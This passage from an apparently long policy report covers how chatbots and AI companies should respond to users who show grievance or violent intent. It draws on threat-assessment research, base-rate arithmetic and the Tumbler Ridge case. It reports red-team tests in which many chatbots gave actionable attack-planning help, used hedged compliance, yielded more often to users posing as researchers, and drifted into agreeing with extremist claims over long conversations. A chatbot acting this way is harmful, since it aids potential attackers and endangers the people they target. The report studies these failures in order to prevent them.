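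Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues combined four studies covering 238 people and found an average correlation of 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is higher than the range of about 0.30 to 0.48 they cite for established tools that predict general violence or reoffending. They treat the high figure as a reason for caution. The results varied widely between studies, and the strongest came from a sample of 44 people, only two of whom had been violent. In every study, the researchers scored the cases after the outcome was known, so hindsight may have raised the attackers' scores. No study tested whether the tool could identify future attackers, and none of the studies comparing violent with non-violent people reported how often it would wrongly flag someone.

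Even if the 75.9 percent figure is correct, it can't be applied to a company's users, because just over half of the sample was violent and very few users are. Suppose the checklist has the same error rate for both groups, so it flags 75.9 percent of violent people and 24.1 percent of the others. In the sample of 58, about 77 percent of those flagged would be violent. Among the 900 million users, the same error rates would flag 68 attackers and 217 million other people, or about one attacker for every 3.2 million people flagged.

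This exaggerates the problem somewhat. The 28 non-violent people were criminals from an extremist movement, and most chatbot users would be much easier to tell apart from terrorists. The checklist would therefore flag well under 24.1 percent of ordinary users. Nobody has measured the actual share, but it would have to be several million times lower than 24.1 percent before most flags were correct. The TRAP-18 is also meant for assessing someone who has already caused concern, not for screening a population, and a trained assessor needs records and interviews to complete it.

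### Measuring grievance in text

A company can't assign a trained assessor to every user, but it can screen every message with software. The simplest method is to count words. For *The Grievance Dictionary*, Van der Vegt, Mozes and colleagues (2020) asked 21 threat assessment experts what they look for in a threatening text, and condensed the answers into 22 categories, including weaponry, desperation, fixation, loneliness and grievance. They collected candidate words for each category, and 2,318 people rated how well the words fitted. The software then calculates what share of a text's words belongs to each category.

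The researchers tested the dictionary and an older general-purpose one on 100-word excerpts from 22 lone-actor terrorists' manifestos. Precision in this table is the share of flagged texts that came from a manifesto.

| Manifesto excerpts compared with | Accuracy | Manifesto excerpts found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts from blogs and forums | 99% | 98% | 43% |
| Posts on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 96% | 99% | 20% |

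The base-rate problem again explains the gap between accuracy and precision, even though the excerpts made up about 1 in 150 of the texts collected for the first comparison, a far higher proportion than in any user base. When the researchers trained the method on manifestos and neutral blog posts, it also failed to distinguish Stormfront posts from ordinary forum posts, with an accuracy of 51 to 55 percent, about the same as chance. Essays in which ordinary people wrote down whatever was on their minds scored higher on desperation, fixation and grievance than abusive messages to politicians did.

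Van der Vegt and colleagues don't consider the dictionary suitable for predicting what people will do. They argue that the important comparison is between violent texts by people who go on to act and equally violent texts by people who don't. A manifesto is easy to tell apart from a hobby blog post, but perhaps only because their subjects differ.

Word counts also don't capture who is speaking or why, so "We condemn these threats" registers the same key word as a threat. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, kept the dictionary's 22 categories but replaced word counts with language models that read each sentence in the context of the whole post. They tested the models on public Facebook posts in English, Italian, French, German and Dutch. One Italian sentence that condemned violence had triggered six of the dictionary's categories. Human annotators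 also found at least one category in 228 of an earlier set of 1,000 sentences that the dictionary had scored at or near zero, though the evidence was slight or ambiguous in all but 27 of the 228.

One measure of accuracy can be read as the chance that a system ranks a sentence that expresses a category above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect system scores 1. On randomly chosen sentences, the dictionary scored 0.63, a model that read the full post scored 0.74, and a similar model trained on human judgements scored 0.77. Context helped most with quotation, implied meaning, and grievances spread over several sentences, and less with condemnation.

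Sarcasm and fiction remain difficult to interpret. The Christchurch attacker filled his manifesto with irony and in-jokes that he meant people to misread. In a conversation with a chatbot, a killer's monologue might read the same whether the user is writing a novel or describing their own plans. Larger models will probably handle much of this better. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) tested three small language models, including on data sets where one class was extremely rare, and found that they performed strongly compared with older methods.

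Even a system that understood every sentence perfectly would flag a huge number of people who are aggrieved but harmless. Tian and Rizoiu found that 12.9 percent of randomly chosen sentences expressed at least one of the 22 categories. The figure for grievance alone would be lower, because the categories include religion and romantic relationships as well as hatred and threats. They also warn that a high score is not evidence of intent, dangerousness or future violence.

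### What threat assessors do with weak signs

Threat assessors can answer much of this well, because they don't judge people by single signs. Ebbrecht (2025), in *Lone-Actor Grievance-Fueled Violence*, describes most anger and dark humour online as noise. In his view it may become a signal when it recurs, intensifies, or appears alongside other risk factors such as isolation, acute stress and contact with like-minded people. He also rejects using risk factors as a checklist, because people with the same risk factors can turn out very differently and people with different ones can commit similar attacks.

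Combining warning signs helps to some extent. If three independent signs are each ten times as common among attackers as among other people, then by Bayes' rule a person who shows all three has a thousand times the usual odds of being an attacker. In the example of 900 million users, that raises the chance to about 1 in 10,000. But real signs often share a cause. A man who reads manifestos, posts on an extremist forum and has extremist friends may be showing the same interest in three ways, in which case multiplying the three ratios would overstate the evidence.

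Some evidence suggests that combinations of warning signs can help identify attackers. Guldimann and Meloy report that the warning behaviours tended to occur together among the 33 attackers but not among the 23 managed cases. According to Amman and colleagues, professionals see high or imminent risk when four signs cluster: preparing an attack, identifying with warriors or past attackers, a burst of activity, and a belief that violence is the only option left. This is promising, but the evidence for clustering comes from one small sample.

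Looking for change over time helps in a different way, because it compares a person with his own past. Somebody who starts making grim jokes after losing his job has changed in a way that somebody who has made them for ten years has not. Preparation is a useful sign because few people do it. Hardly any of the millions of people who hate an institution work out when its building is busiest, and some of those who do have an innocent reason, such as planning a delivery.

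An assessor also asks what a sign means in a particular person's life. Gill and Vitro, in *Science of violent extremism risk assessment and management*, call this moving from prevalence to relevance. They give the example of alcohol abuse, which often immediately precedes domestic violence, while an extremist may have replaced drinking with extremism. *The Base Rate Study* makes a similar point about troubled relationships, which were more common among the public than among the terrorists but could still be central to one person's case. Gill and Vitro also want assessors to give more weight to protective factors. In the survey, the public were more likely than the terrorists to have children, a job and some university education. A chatbot company usually doesn't know these things about a user unless the user mentions them.

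The other part of the reply is that an assessor's job is to decide who needs help, who needs watching and who needs neither. Guldimann and Meloy accept that attacks are too rare to predict accurately, and compare threat assessment to public health during a pandemic, when doctors protect vulnerable people without predicting which of them will fall ill. CREST's *Risky business* similarly argues that the 125 lone-actor cases are not good enough for statistical prediction about individuals, but that few people would abandon risk assessment altogether.

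This is reasonable, but choosing whom to help or watch still means ranking people by risk, so there will still be false positives. The harm each one does depends on the response. A kind reply or the offer of a helpline does little harm to someone who was never going to attack, and they may need it anyway. Surveillance can do more harm. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues list stigma, unjustified repression and harmful interventions among the consequences of overestimating risk.

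Attackers are also far more common among the people assessors see than among a company's users, because somebody has usually already worried about the person being assessed. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 people whom relatives or colleagues report would go on to attack. With the error rates assumed for the TRAP-18 above, about one in 32 flagged people would be an attacker, compared with one in 3.2 million flagged users if a company screened everyone.

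A company could briefly review many more people than that. Spending half an hour on each of the 900,000 users flagged in the example would take 450,000 hours a year, or about 250 full-time staff. A proper assessment, with interviews and records, might take 20 hours per person, which would require about 10,000 staff. An AI company also has no authority to demand most of the records.

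## How a chatbot should answer a user who shows grievance or intent

An AI company can't interview everyone its software flags, but its chatbot already replies to all of them. A reply costs almost nothing, comes during the conversation, and does an innocent user little harm if it is well judged. It is therefore the only response to weak warning signs that a company can use with hundreds of millions of people. In two tests published in 2026, many chatbots replied badly to users who seemed to be planning violence.

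### How chatbots replied in tests

The first test was *Killer Apps*, which the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published with CNN in March 2026. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios, including school shootings and political assassinations. In each conversation, they sent two messages that signalled an interest in violence and two that asked for practical help. The chatbots gave what the researchers considered actionable assistance in about 75 percent of 720 responses and discouraged violence in 12 percent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

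Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent, while only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses, while the other nine chatbots averaged about 5 percent, assuming each chatbot gave the same number of responses. A reply counted as discouragement only if it recognised the violent intent and warned of safety, moral or legal consequences, according to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*. My AI's results show that a chatbot can refuse most requests without reliably discouraging violence.

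OpenAI and Google said they had introduced newer models since the test, which ran in November and December 2025. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* described the study as limited in scope and statistical rigour. Some of the assistance was slight, since anyone can find a campus map or the address of a party's headquarters with a search engine. The test is therefore better evidence about encouragement than about uplift. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", as if the project were an ordinary hobby. That tone may affect someone with a simple plan more than the advice does.

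The second test was the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism published in July. This is the 27-model pilot that compared chatbots' answers with web searches. Each prompt was a single message with no earlier conversation. The models refused 57 percent of prompts outright. Another 15 percent of responses were "hedged compliance", where a model begins by refusing but then supplies the content.

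The testers also changed the stated reason for a request but kept its technical content the same. Models complied 17 percent of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user claimed to be a researcher. These averages appear to include two models that third parties had altered to comply with almost everything. If the averages weight every model equally, the remaining 25 complied with about 11 percent of the openly harmful requests and 38 percent of the "research" ones.

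*Guardrails Under Test* treats this dependence on stated intent as a structural weakness, because a malicious user can lie. That is true of a careful attacker, but few of the lone actors in the case studies are known to have tried to keep their plots secret, so many people like them might not think to lie. Paying attention to stated intent is sensible with such users. The 11 percent is more worrying, because there is no good reason for a model to help a user cause harm after the user has stated that intent.

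Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about blades or acquiring firearms, even though lone attackers use firearms more often than explosives and kill far more people with them. The difference is partly defensible, because technical advice helps a bomb-maker far more than a gunman, and many people have lawful reasons to ask about buying a gun or sharpening a knife. That defense no longer holds once a user has said they want to hurt someone, and a refusal rate averaged over requests with different purposes doesn't measure how often models fail in that situation.

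### Later tests with longer conversations

In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) more closely simulated how an aggrieved person might use a chatbot. They work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project. Two analysts held ten-turn conversations with ten chatbots about hostility to Jews, women or migrants. The simulated user was curious about these ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. The analysts scored all 1,800 responses for risk, from 1 (none) to 5 (critical).

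Arya, a chatbot from the far-right social network Gab, gave high-risk replies 90 percent of the time. The rate among the nine mainstream chatbots was one in 30, and no chatbot encouraged violence outright. But the mainstream chatbots were no more careful with a user who wanted to act than with one who was curious. The average risk score was 1.7 for the user who wanted to act and 1.8 for the curious user. The most protective kind of reply, which rebutted the user's claims and also gave detailed guidance or sources of support, made up 45.1 percent of replies to the curious user but 35.6 percent of replies to the user who wanted to act.

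In June, *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI over several turns on six kinds of online harm. About 35 percent of 420 attempts produced the full harmful content. The rate was 67 percent for Gemini's public app, 38 percent for ChatGPT's and 5 percent for Meta AI's. Meta AI's result isn't directly comparable with its 97 percent in the CCDH test, which covered different harms. But in the meantime Meta had told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, and its app now uses a filter to block many requests before the model can answer.

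The companies' safety documents for recent models contain little about this kind of user. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention testing on extremism, as GNET points out, but neither company defines the term there, and Google's document for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar passage. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes a benchmark in preparation that would use long simulated conversations, with scenarios checked by people who help others leave violent movements.

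### Four situations

The right response depends on how much the user has revealed. The table below separates four situations. Its entries are judgements based on research on lone attackers and on chatbots, and nobody has tested them on people who were really planning violence.

| Situation | Give | Withhold | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance alone | Sympathy; practical help with the dispute | Agreement that the other person is malicious | What happened; what outcome the user wants |
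| Grievance with admiration for violence | Open disagreement about violence | Praise for attackers; help with a manifesto | Whether the user is thinking of hurting anyone, including himself |
| Ordinary request after such signals | Help with any legitimate purpose behind it | Details that would help him reach or harm the person | What he needs the information for |
| Stated intent | A plain refusal; reasons to wait; a crisis line or emergency number | Anything that would help with the attack | Whether he is alone; who could be with him now |

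Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has lost his job at a county office after eleven years, that his supervisor lied about him, and that nobody will listen. Millions of people could write the same thing, and hardly any of them will attack anyone. The model should acknowledge that this is a hard way to lose a job, ask what reasons the office gave, and offer to help him draft an appeal. The model has only his side of the story, so it should not agree that his supervisor set out to ruin him. In the experiments on sycophancy, that kind of agreement made people more convinced that they were right in a quarrel. The model also should not warn him about violence, because he hasn't mentioned any and might take the warning as another false accusation.

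A chatbot can acknowledge a user's feelings without agreeing with his account of events. Dukić and colleagues recorded the two separately and found that chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 38.8 percent of replies that offered counterarguments and 26.4 percent of replies that accepted his claims without question.

Some messages later, the man mentions somebody who shot his own former colleagues and writes that at least people listened to him afterwards. Plenty of angry people make remarks like this, but it may also mean that he identifies with earlier attackers. The model should disagree openly instead of treating the shooting as a matter with two sides. Then it should ask him directly whether he is thinking of hurting his supervisor or himself. It should ask about both because many attackers are suicidal, and a suicidal man who would never attack anyone also needs help.

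Chatbots seem to respond much better to suicidal users than to violent ones. In the chat logs of people whom a chatbot had harmed, Moore and colleagues found that the chatbot discouraged the harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7 percent of cases where the user expressed violent thoughts about others. Companies could start by bringing responses to violent thoughts up to the standard of those to suicidal thoughts.

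The man replies that he was only venting, then asks what time the office closes and where the staff park. From anyone else this would be a routine question, and he could find out most of the answer himself. The argument for caution is that few aggrieved people work out a building's routine, and that a cheerful answer would ignore the possibility that he might be planning an attack. The model should explain that it is hesitating because of what he wrote earlier, and ask what he needs. If he wants to deliver his appeal, it can help him send it by email or post. If he asks for a soup recipe, it should give him one, because its caution should cover only requests connected with his supervisor or with ways of hurting people.

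This third situation resembles the CCDH test, in which each request for help followed signs of interest in violence. According to CCDH's slides, published by the European Commission platform Better Internet for Kids (2026), Claude refused once it had detected the user's intent.

Finally, the man writes that he is going to the office on Friday to make her pay. The model should refuse to help with anything connected to this and tell him plainly not to do it. It should also encourage him to wait, since the intention to attack can fade, and ask whether someone could stay with him tonight. If he has a weapon, it should urge him to leave it with someone else. It should avoid debating whether the supervisor deserves punishment, because that would take him through the grievance again. If he then says he was joking, the model should stay cautious, since it can't check and caution does little harm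 to someone who was joking. It also must not promise secrecy, because the company's staff may read the conversation and, in a serious case, contact the police.

### What the companies' rules say about stated intent

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, treats clear ill intent as a reason to refuse help that Claude would otherwise give. In its example, Claude should help a user reset the password to an online bank account, but not if the user adds that the account belongs to his grandmother and that he wants to steal her money.

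OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, lists preventing serious harm to users or others among its goals. OpenAI has since replaced that version. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is more specific, and says the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The models may discuss violence when someone asks a neutral question for historical, educational or preventive reasons, but they should leave out operational detail.

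Both companies therefore accept that a stated purpose can turn an acceptable request into one the model should refuse. The first and last of the four situations are fairly easy under these rules, but the middle two are harder because the user hasn't stated a purpose and the model has to infer one.

### Partial answers and the whole conversation

One of the two main ways a model can handle an uncertain case is to give a partial answer, which omits the harmful detail and helps with the rest. OpenAI calls its version "safe completion". For example, if a user asks about a past attack, the model could explain the attacker's motives and what others noticed, but leave out how he got his weapon to work. Partial answers and hedged compliance both often begin with a note of caution, so a tester has to check whether the harmful detail is missing to tell them apart.

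The other way is to judge a request in light of everything that came before it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice when earlier signs of distress or harmful intent change the meaning of an ordinary-looking request. ChatGPT should then refuse, try to calm the user, and guide them towards support.

Long conversations often make models less careful. In the test by Dukić and colleagues, the average risk score excluding Arya rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. The score for Nomi, a companion app, rose most, by 1.5 points, and Nomi sometimes rejected an extremist claim early on and adopted it by the end. Claude's score did not rise, so the drift isn't inevitable, at least over ten turns. The researchers suggest that models may drift because their early objections lose influence as the conversation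 grows, and because their training rewards them for agreeing with the user.

### Notes carried between conversations

A model that reads the whole conversation still misses what the user wrote in other conversations. If the man from the county office praises the gunman in one chat, then later opens a new one and asks only when the office closes, nothing in the new chat looks unusual.

OpenAI announced its answer, safety summaries, in May 2026. When a conversation contains signs of a serious risk, a separate model writes a short factual note about them. ChatGPT can consult the note in later conversations if the note becomes relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it only for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. In the invented case, the note might record that the user had blamed his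 supervisor for his dismissal and admired a workplace shooter. ChatGPT would then have a reason to ask why he wanted the closing time.

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated cases. The first row below covers risk that emerges within one long conversation, and the second covers risk spread over several conversations.

| Where the risk emerged | Improvement, harm to others | Improvement, suicide and self-harm |
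|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Across several conversations | 52% | 39% |

The figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting rates. If ChatGPT had responded safely in 40 percent of the harm-to-others cases that spanned several conversations, a relative improvement of 52 percent would bring it to about 61 percent, still failing in almost four cases out of ten. The gain within a single conversation may be small because ChatGPT already did well there, or because the problem is harder to fix.

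The notes can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat someone as suspicious for reasons he can't guess. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for ordinary chats, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT treats a crime writer when a note mistakes his villain's plans for his own. A note also doesn't help if a dangerous user moves to another company's chatbot.

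### Refusing or continuing to talk

CCDH's chief executive wrote that the requests in its test should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". He is right about practical help. It is harder to decide whether the model should keep talking to the person after refusing.

Continuing the conversation can make things worse. The chatbot in the Windsor Castle case gave the man company and approval for weeks, and in the delusion tests GPT-5.4 discouraged violence less often as the conversation history grew longer. A refusal is also easier to get right than a long conversation. If a model handles each turn well 97 percent of the time, and the turns are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of getting through 30 turns without a mistake. At 99 percent, the chance is 74 percent.

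A chatbot's mistakes cluster within conversations. Dukić and colleagues found that when a mainstream chatbot accepted the user's claims uncritically, it did so again on the next turn 39 percent of the time, about twice the overall rate. So fewer conversations contain a mistake than if mistakes were spread evenly, but those that do are likely to contain several. When the threat is a lone attacker, a few conversations that go badly wrong are probably more dangerous than many small lapses spread across different users.

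Ending the conversation also has drawbacks. A man who believes that nobody will listen may take this as confirmation. If he moves to a service like Arya or to a model on his own computer, the company loses the chance to influence him and to notice if he gets worse. Dukić and colleagues argue that disengagement doesn't reduce the underlying risk, and they cite the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose account OpenAI had blocked months before the shooting. A chatbot also already has such a user's attention, which prevention workers may find hard to get. Blasiak (2026) writes in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* that people who work to prevent extremism struggle to reach those who rarely attend offline programmes.

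Disengagement often didn't last in the tests. After a mainstream chatbot declined to continue with a topic, its next reply accepted the user's claims uncritically 38 percent of the time, though there were only 34 such refusals. Some attempts to avoid a subject were strange, as when Replika answered a hostile claim about Jews and the war in Gaza by thanking the user for a pair of jeans.

The risk scores can't show whether challenging an aggrieved user is safer than disengaging. Replies that challenged the user and offered guidance or support averaged 1.2, compared with 1.6 for disengagement and 2.6 for uncritical acceptance. But the scoring guide gave the lowest score to replies that explicitly rejected harmful premises, so replies that challenged the user were bound to score low. The simulated users were also analysts following a script, so nobody could observe what a real person would have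 done after a refusal. The gap between disengagement and uncritical acceptance does support the conclusion that a model should decline to discuss a user's grievance if it can't do so without agreeing with him.

There is little evidence from real users about the risks of either continuing the conversation or refusing. In December 2025, GNET still counted the Windsor Castle case as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise himself towards political violence. That suggests the worst outcome of continuing the conversation is rare, or that investigators rarely confirm it. No known study shows how often a chatbot's refusal deepens a grievance.

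Threat assessors generally try to keep some contact with a person who worries them, because cutting him off removes both their influence and their information. For similar reasons, a study of leakage among American mass shooters warned against expelling or prosecuting people who reveal their plans. But an assessor who stays in contact can also call the person's family, visit him and check whether he has bought a gun. A chatbot usually can't do any of this, so the assessors' advice applies to it only in part.

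The best compromise is probably to refuse the help, stay in the conversation briefly, and use that time to bring in another person. In the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, a single tailored message produced most of the effect, so a useful exchange can be short. The model could ask who the man trusts and help him write to that person. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. If the man only wants to go over his supervisor's faults again, the model should say that it has nothing to add and repeat where he can get help. This would be hardest to do in companion apps, since their makers design them to keep people talking.

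### Novelists, researchers and frightened people

Because attackers are so rare, nearly everyone who receives a cautious reply will be harmless. A company should therefore choose replies that a harmless person can put up with. This rules out accusations but usually allows clarifying questions.

Novelists lose little from partial answers, because a thriller needs a convincing killer, with his resentment and self-pity, but not a weapon that would work. A model can write the killer's monologue and keep the details of the weapon vague, as many published novels do. It should be more cautious if the victim in the story has the name and workplace of someone the user has been complaining about.

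Researchers lose more, because they sometimes need the detail. The benchmark suggests that claiming to be a researcher more than doubles a user's chance of getting it. If companies closed this gap by distrusting everyone who mentions research, they would punish honest users for other people's lies. Giving everyone the same answer, whatever reason they offer, would be fairer. That answer would cover how common an attack is, what causes it and how others have prevented it, but not working instructions, which very few researchers need from a chatbot.

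Steel and colleagues argue that the market does little about harmful answers but corrects excessive caution by itself, because a user who meets too many refusals can switch to another product. That is plausible for a novelist but less true of someone frightened, who may ask only once.

A woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her might ask how such attacks usually begin, whether a court can take away his guns, and when his shift ends so that she can collect her belongings safely. Her messages contain a grievance, a particular man, a weapon and a schedule, so a system that looks for those features would flag her. If the model asks what is going on, she can explain. An attacker could tell the same story, so the model still shouldn't try to work out the man's movements. But it can tell her about protective orders, suggest that she ask the police to go with her to collect her things,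 and help her find a domestic violence service that will plan the visit with her.

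## When a company should ban a user or alert the police

Most users whose messages suggest violence get only a reply from the chatbot. In a small number of cases, employees read the conversation and decide whether to close the account, tell someone outside the company, or leave the user alone. OpenAI made that decision in June 2025 about a user who went on to kill eight people. Much of what outsiders know about how AI companies handle such cases comes from the aftermath of those killings.

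### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Employees reviewed whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to make a referral, which means reporting a case to the police on the company's own initiative. They banned the account but did not refer it. OpenAI's vice president of global policy later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

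The teenager also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, she killed two members of her family at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

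The ban became public on 21 February, through reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary sent her letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers met the company. She wrote that OpenAI had since changed its criteria and would now refer the same account to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April that the company had not alerted them.

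Families, survivors and the province of British Columbia have sued OpenAI. The table separates what the company has confirmed from what the plaintiffs allege, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) and TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

| Subject | Confirmed by OpenAI | Alleged in the lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
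| The flag | An automated system detected the account, and people reviewed it | The system flagged it for gun violence and attack planning |
| The referral | The case didn't meet the threshold then, but would now | A safety team recommended telling the police, and company leaders overruled it |
| The second account | OpenAI found it after the attack and gave it to the police | The attacker used it to continue planning |

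The allegation about the overruled recommendation matters most for other companies. If it is true, better criteria might not have helped, because some employees already thought the case serious enough to refer, and leaders could have overruled them again. The plaintiffs disagree about who was responsible. In the September suits, survivors attribute the decision to the chief global affairs officer, while British Columbia names Altman and other senior executives. OpenAI denies that its global affairs team blocked a referral, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Its chief strategy officer said that the global affairs chief had no part in the original decision and that the investigators do not report to him. No court has tested the plaintiffs' claims or OpenAI's denial.

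O'Leary wrote in her letter that experts had helped OpenAI refine its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. If OpenAI was already using the new criteria by then, it could have applied them to accounts it had banned earlier and might have found this one. She doesn't mention any such recheck. Rechecking banned accounts would be an easy precaution for any company that loosens its criteria, since employees have already picked out the relevant accounts.

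### From an automated flag to a referral

OpenAI described its procedure in April 2026. Automated systems, including some that use reasoning models, scan what users write and do. When they flag something, trained employees read it together with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case for a more detailed investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

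Only a limited number of cases reach the detailed investigation, where OpenAI assesses the overall risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

To ban a user, a reviewer has to establish that they broke a rule, which the conversation usually shows. But deciding whether to alert the police means predicting what the user will do, and the conversation may be poor evidence of that. Many users will therefore have broken the rules on violence without seeming likely to attack soon. The company bans these users without telling anyone, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

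The procedure also depends on having enough reviewers, because a good threshold is of little use if nobody reads the conversation until weeks later. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

### The old threshold and the revised one

OpenAI revised its threshold from credible and imminent planning to credible and imminent risk, which reviewers can find even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means or a time.

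Research on lone attackers supports this change. Schuurman and colleagues studied 55 lone actors and found that only about a quarter disclosed specific intentions to anyone, while about a third spoke of wanting to commit an unspecified attack. If 20 people planning attacks made such statements to a chatbot at the same rates, a reviewer who required specific plans would recognise about five of them. A reviewer who also acted on unspecific statements would recognise up to 12, depending on how much the two groups overlap. People may tell a chatbot more or less than they tell a friend, so the true numbers could be quite different.

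The revised criteria will also flag more people who would never attack anyone. Few users name a victim and a date. Far more are fascinated by shootings and hint at violence, and because attacks are rare, nearly all of these users are harmless. Reviewers therefore need some other sign that a user is moving towards an attack, such as research into a particular place or a sudden change in how the user writes.

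Both versions require the danger to be imminent, which may be the harder condition to meet. Lone attackers often reveal something years before they act. In the Tumbler Ridge case, almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack. OpenAI now says it would refer that account to the police, so either it reads "imminent" more loosely than before or the conversations suggested that an attack would come sooner than it did.

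Requiring a threat to be imminent before alerting the police also works badly with a ban. A company that considers a user dangerous but not yet ready to attack would need to keep watching him to notice when that changed. Once it has banned him, it can't do that unless he returns and it recognises him.

### What a ban achieves

A ban ends the help and encouragement that a user gets from one chatbot. It is most useful when he is using the chatbot to solve a technical problem or keep up his resolve, and of little use when he already has a gun and a plan. A ban also lets the company stop taking part in something it finds abhorrent, which is a legitimate reason to ban him even if he can get the same answers elsewhere.

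A ban's effect lasts longer when the user can't easily return. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second account, and many other companies offer chatbots. If a banned user returns under another name, a reviewer who sees a worrying message on the new account may not know that the same person was banned for something worse.

A user may see a ban as one more rejection, or as a sign that someone noticed and that he should stop. There is no good evidence on which reaction is more common.

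A temporary pause is one alternative. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI announced measures in October for users who seem fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. ChatGPT will be able to end such a chat automatically, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A pause interrupts the user's preoccupation without giving him a strong reason to open another account, and gives reviewers time to read what he wrote. It would be a poor response to someone who seems ready to act, because he could attack while the account is paused.

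A company could also leave the account open but have the model refuse anything related to violence. That would let the company keep monitoring the user, but the decision would be hard to defend if he then attacked someone. It would also mean watching a person who doesn't know he is under suspicion, possibly for months. This option is easier to justify when the company has already referred the user to the police, who can decide what to do next.

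If reviewers believe a user is planning an attack, banning him without referring the case to anyone is probably the worst available response. The company has decided he is too dangerous to keep as a customer, but nobody who could help or stop him finds out. Companies should therefore have someone trained in threat assessment do a second review of every ban for suspected attack planning and decide whether anyone else needs to know.

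### Telling someone other than the police

A company has a few other options, which depend on who is available to help. The simplest is to direct the user to crisis support. O'Leary promised that ChatGPT would do more to refer people to services in their own country or region. This suits the many users who are suicidal or distressed, but it requires the user to contact the service, which someone content with his plan won't do.

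The trusted contact feature that OpenAI announced in April has a similar limit, because the user must name the contact in advance and an isolated man may have nobody to name.

Parents can often do more, since they may control a teenager's access to a gun. Parents who have linked their account to their child's can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if it detects signs of acute distress. Since July, it has also alerted them when it closes a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin reports. OpenAI is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. Before sending an alert, a company should check whether the user has threatened his family. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed two relatives before she went to the school, and prosecutors in Massachusetts allege that the teenager in Acton had used ChatGPT for stories about killing his family. In cases like these, a parent who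 confronts the child may be in danger, so the company may need to alert the police first.

A threat assessment team may be better able to judge a doubtful case than any of these people. Some schools, universities, employers and police forces have such teams, which bring together people who know different things about a person. A teacher may know that a student has stopped attending, for example, while a police officer can check whether there is a gun at home. The team can offer treatment or support, and turn to arrest only if it has to.

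But an AI company usually doesn't know where a user works or studies, many places have no team, and telling an employer about a worker's private messages could get him fired. A practical solution would be for each country to have a single unit, staffed by police and mental health professionals, that receives reports from all AI companies. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, which deals with people fixated on public figures, is already staffed this way. O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, which would speed up referrals but not provide the mental health expertise.

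### Whether a company has a duty to warn

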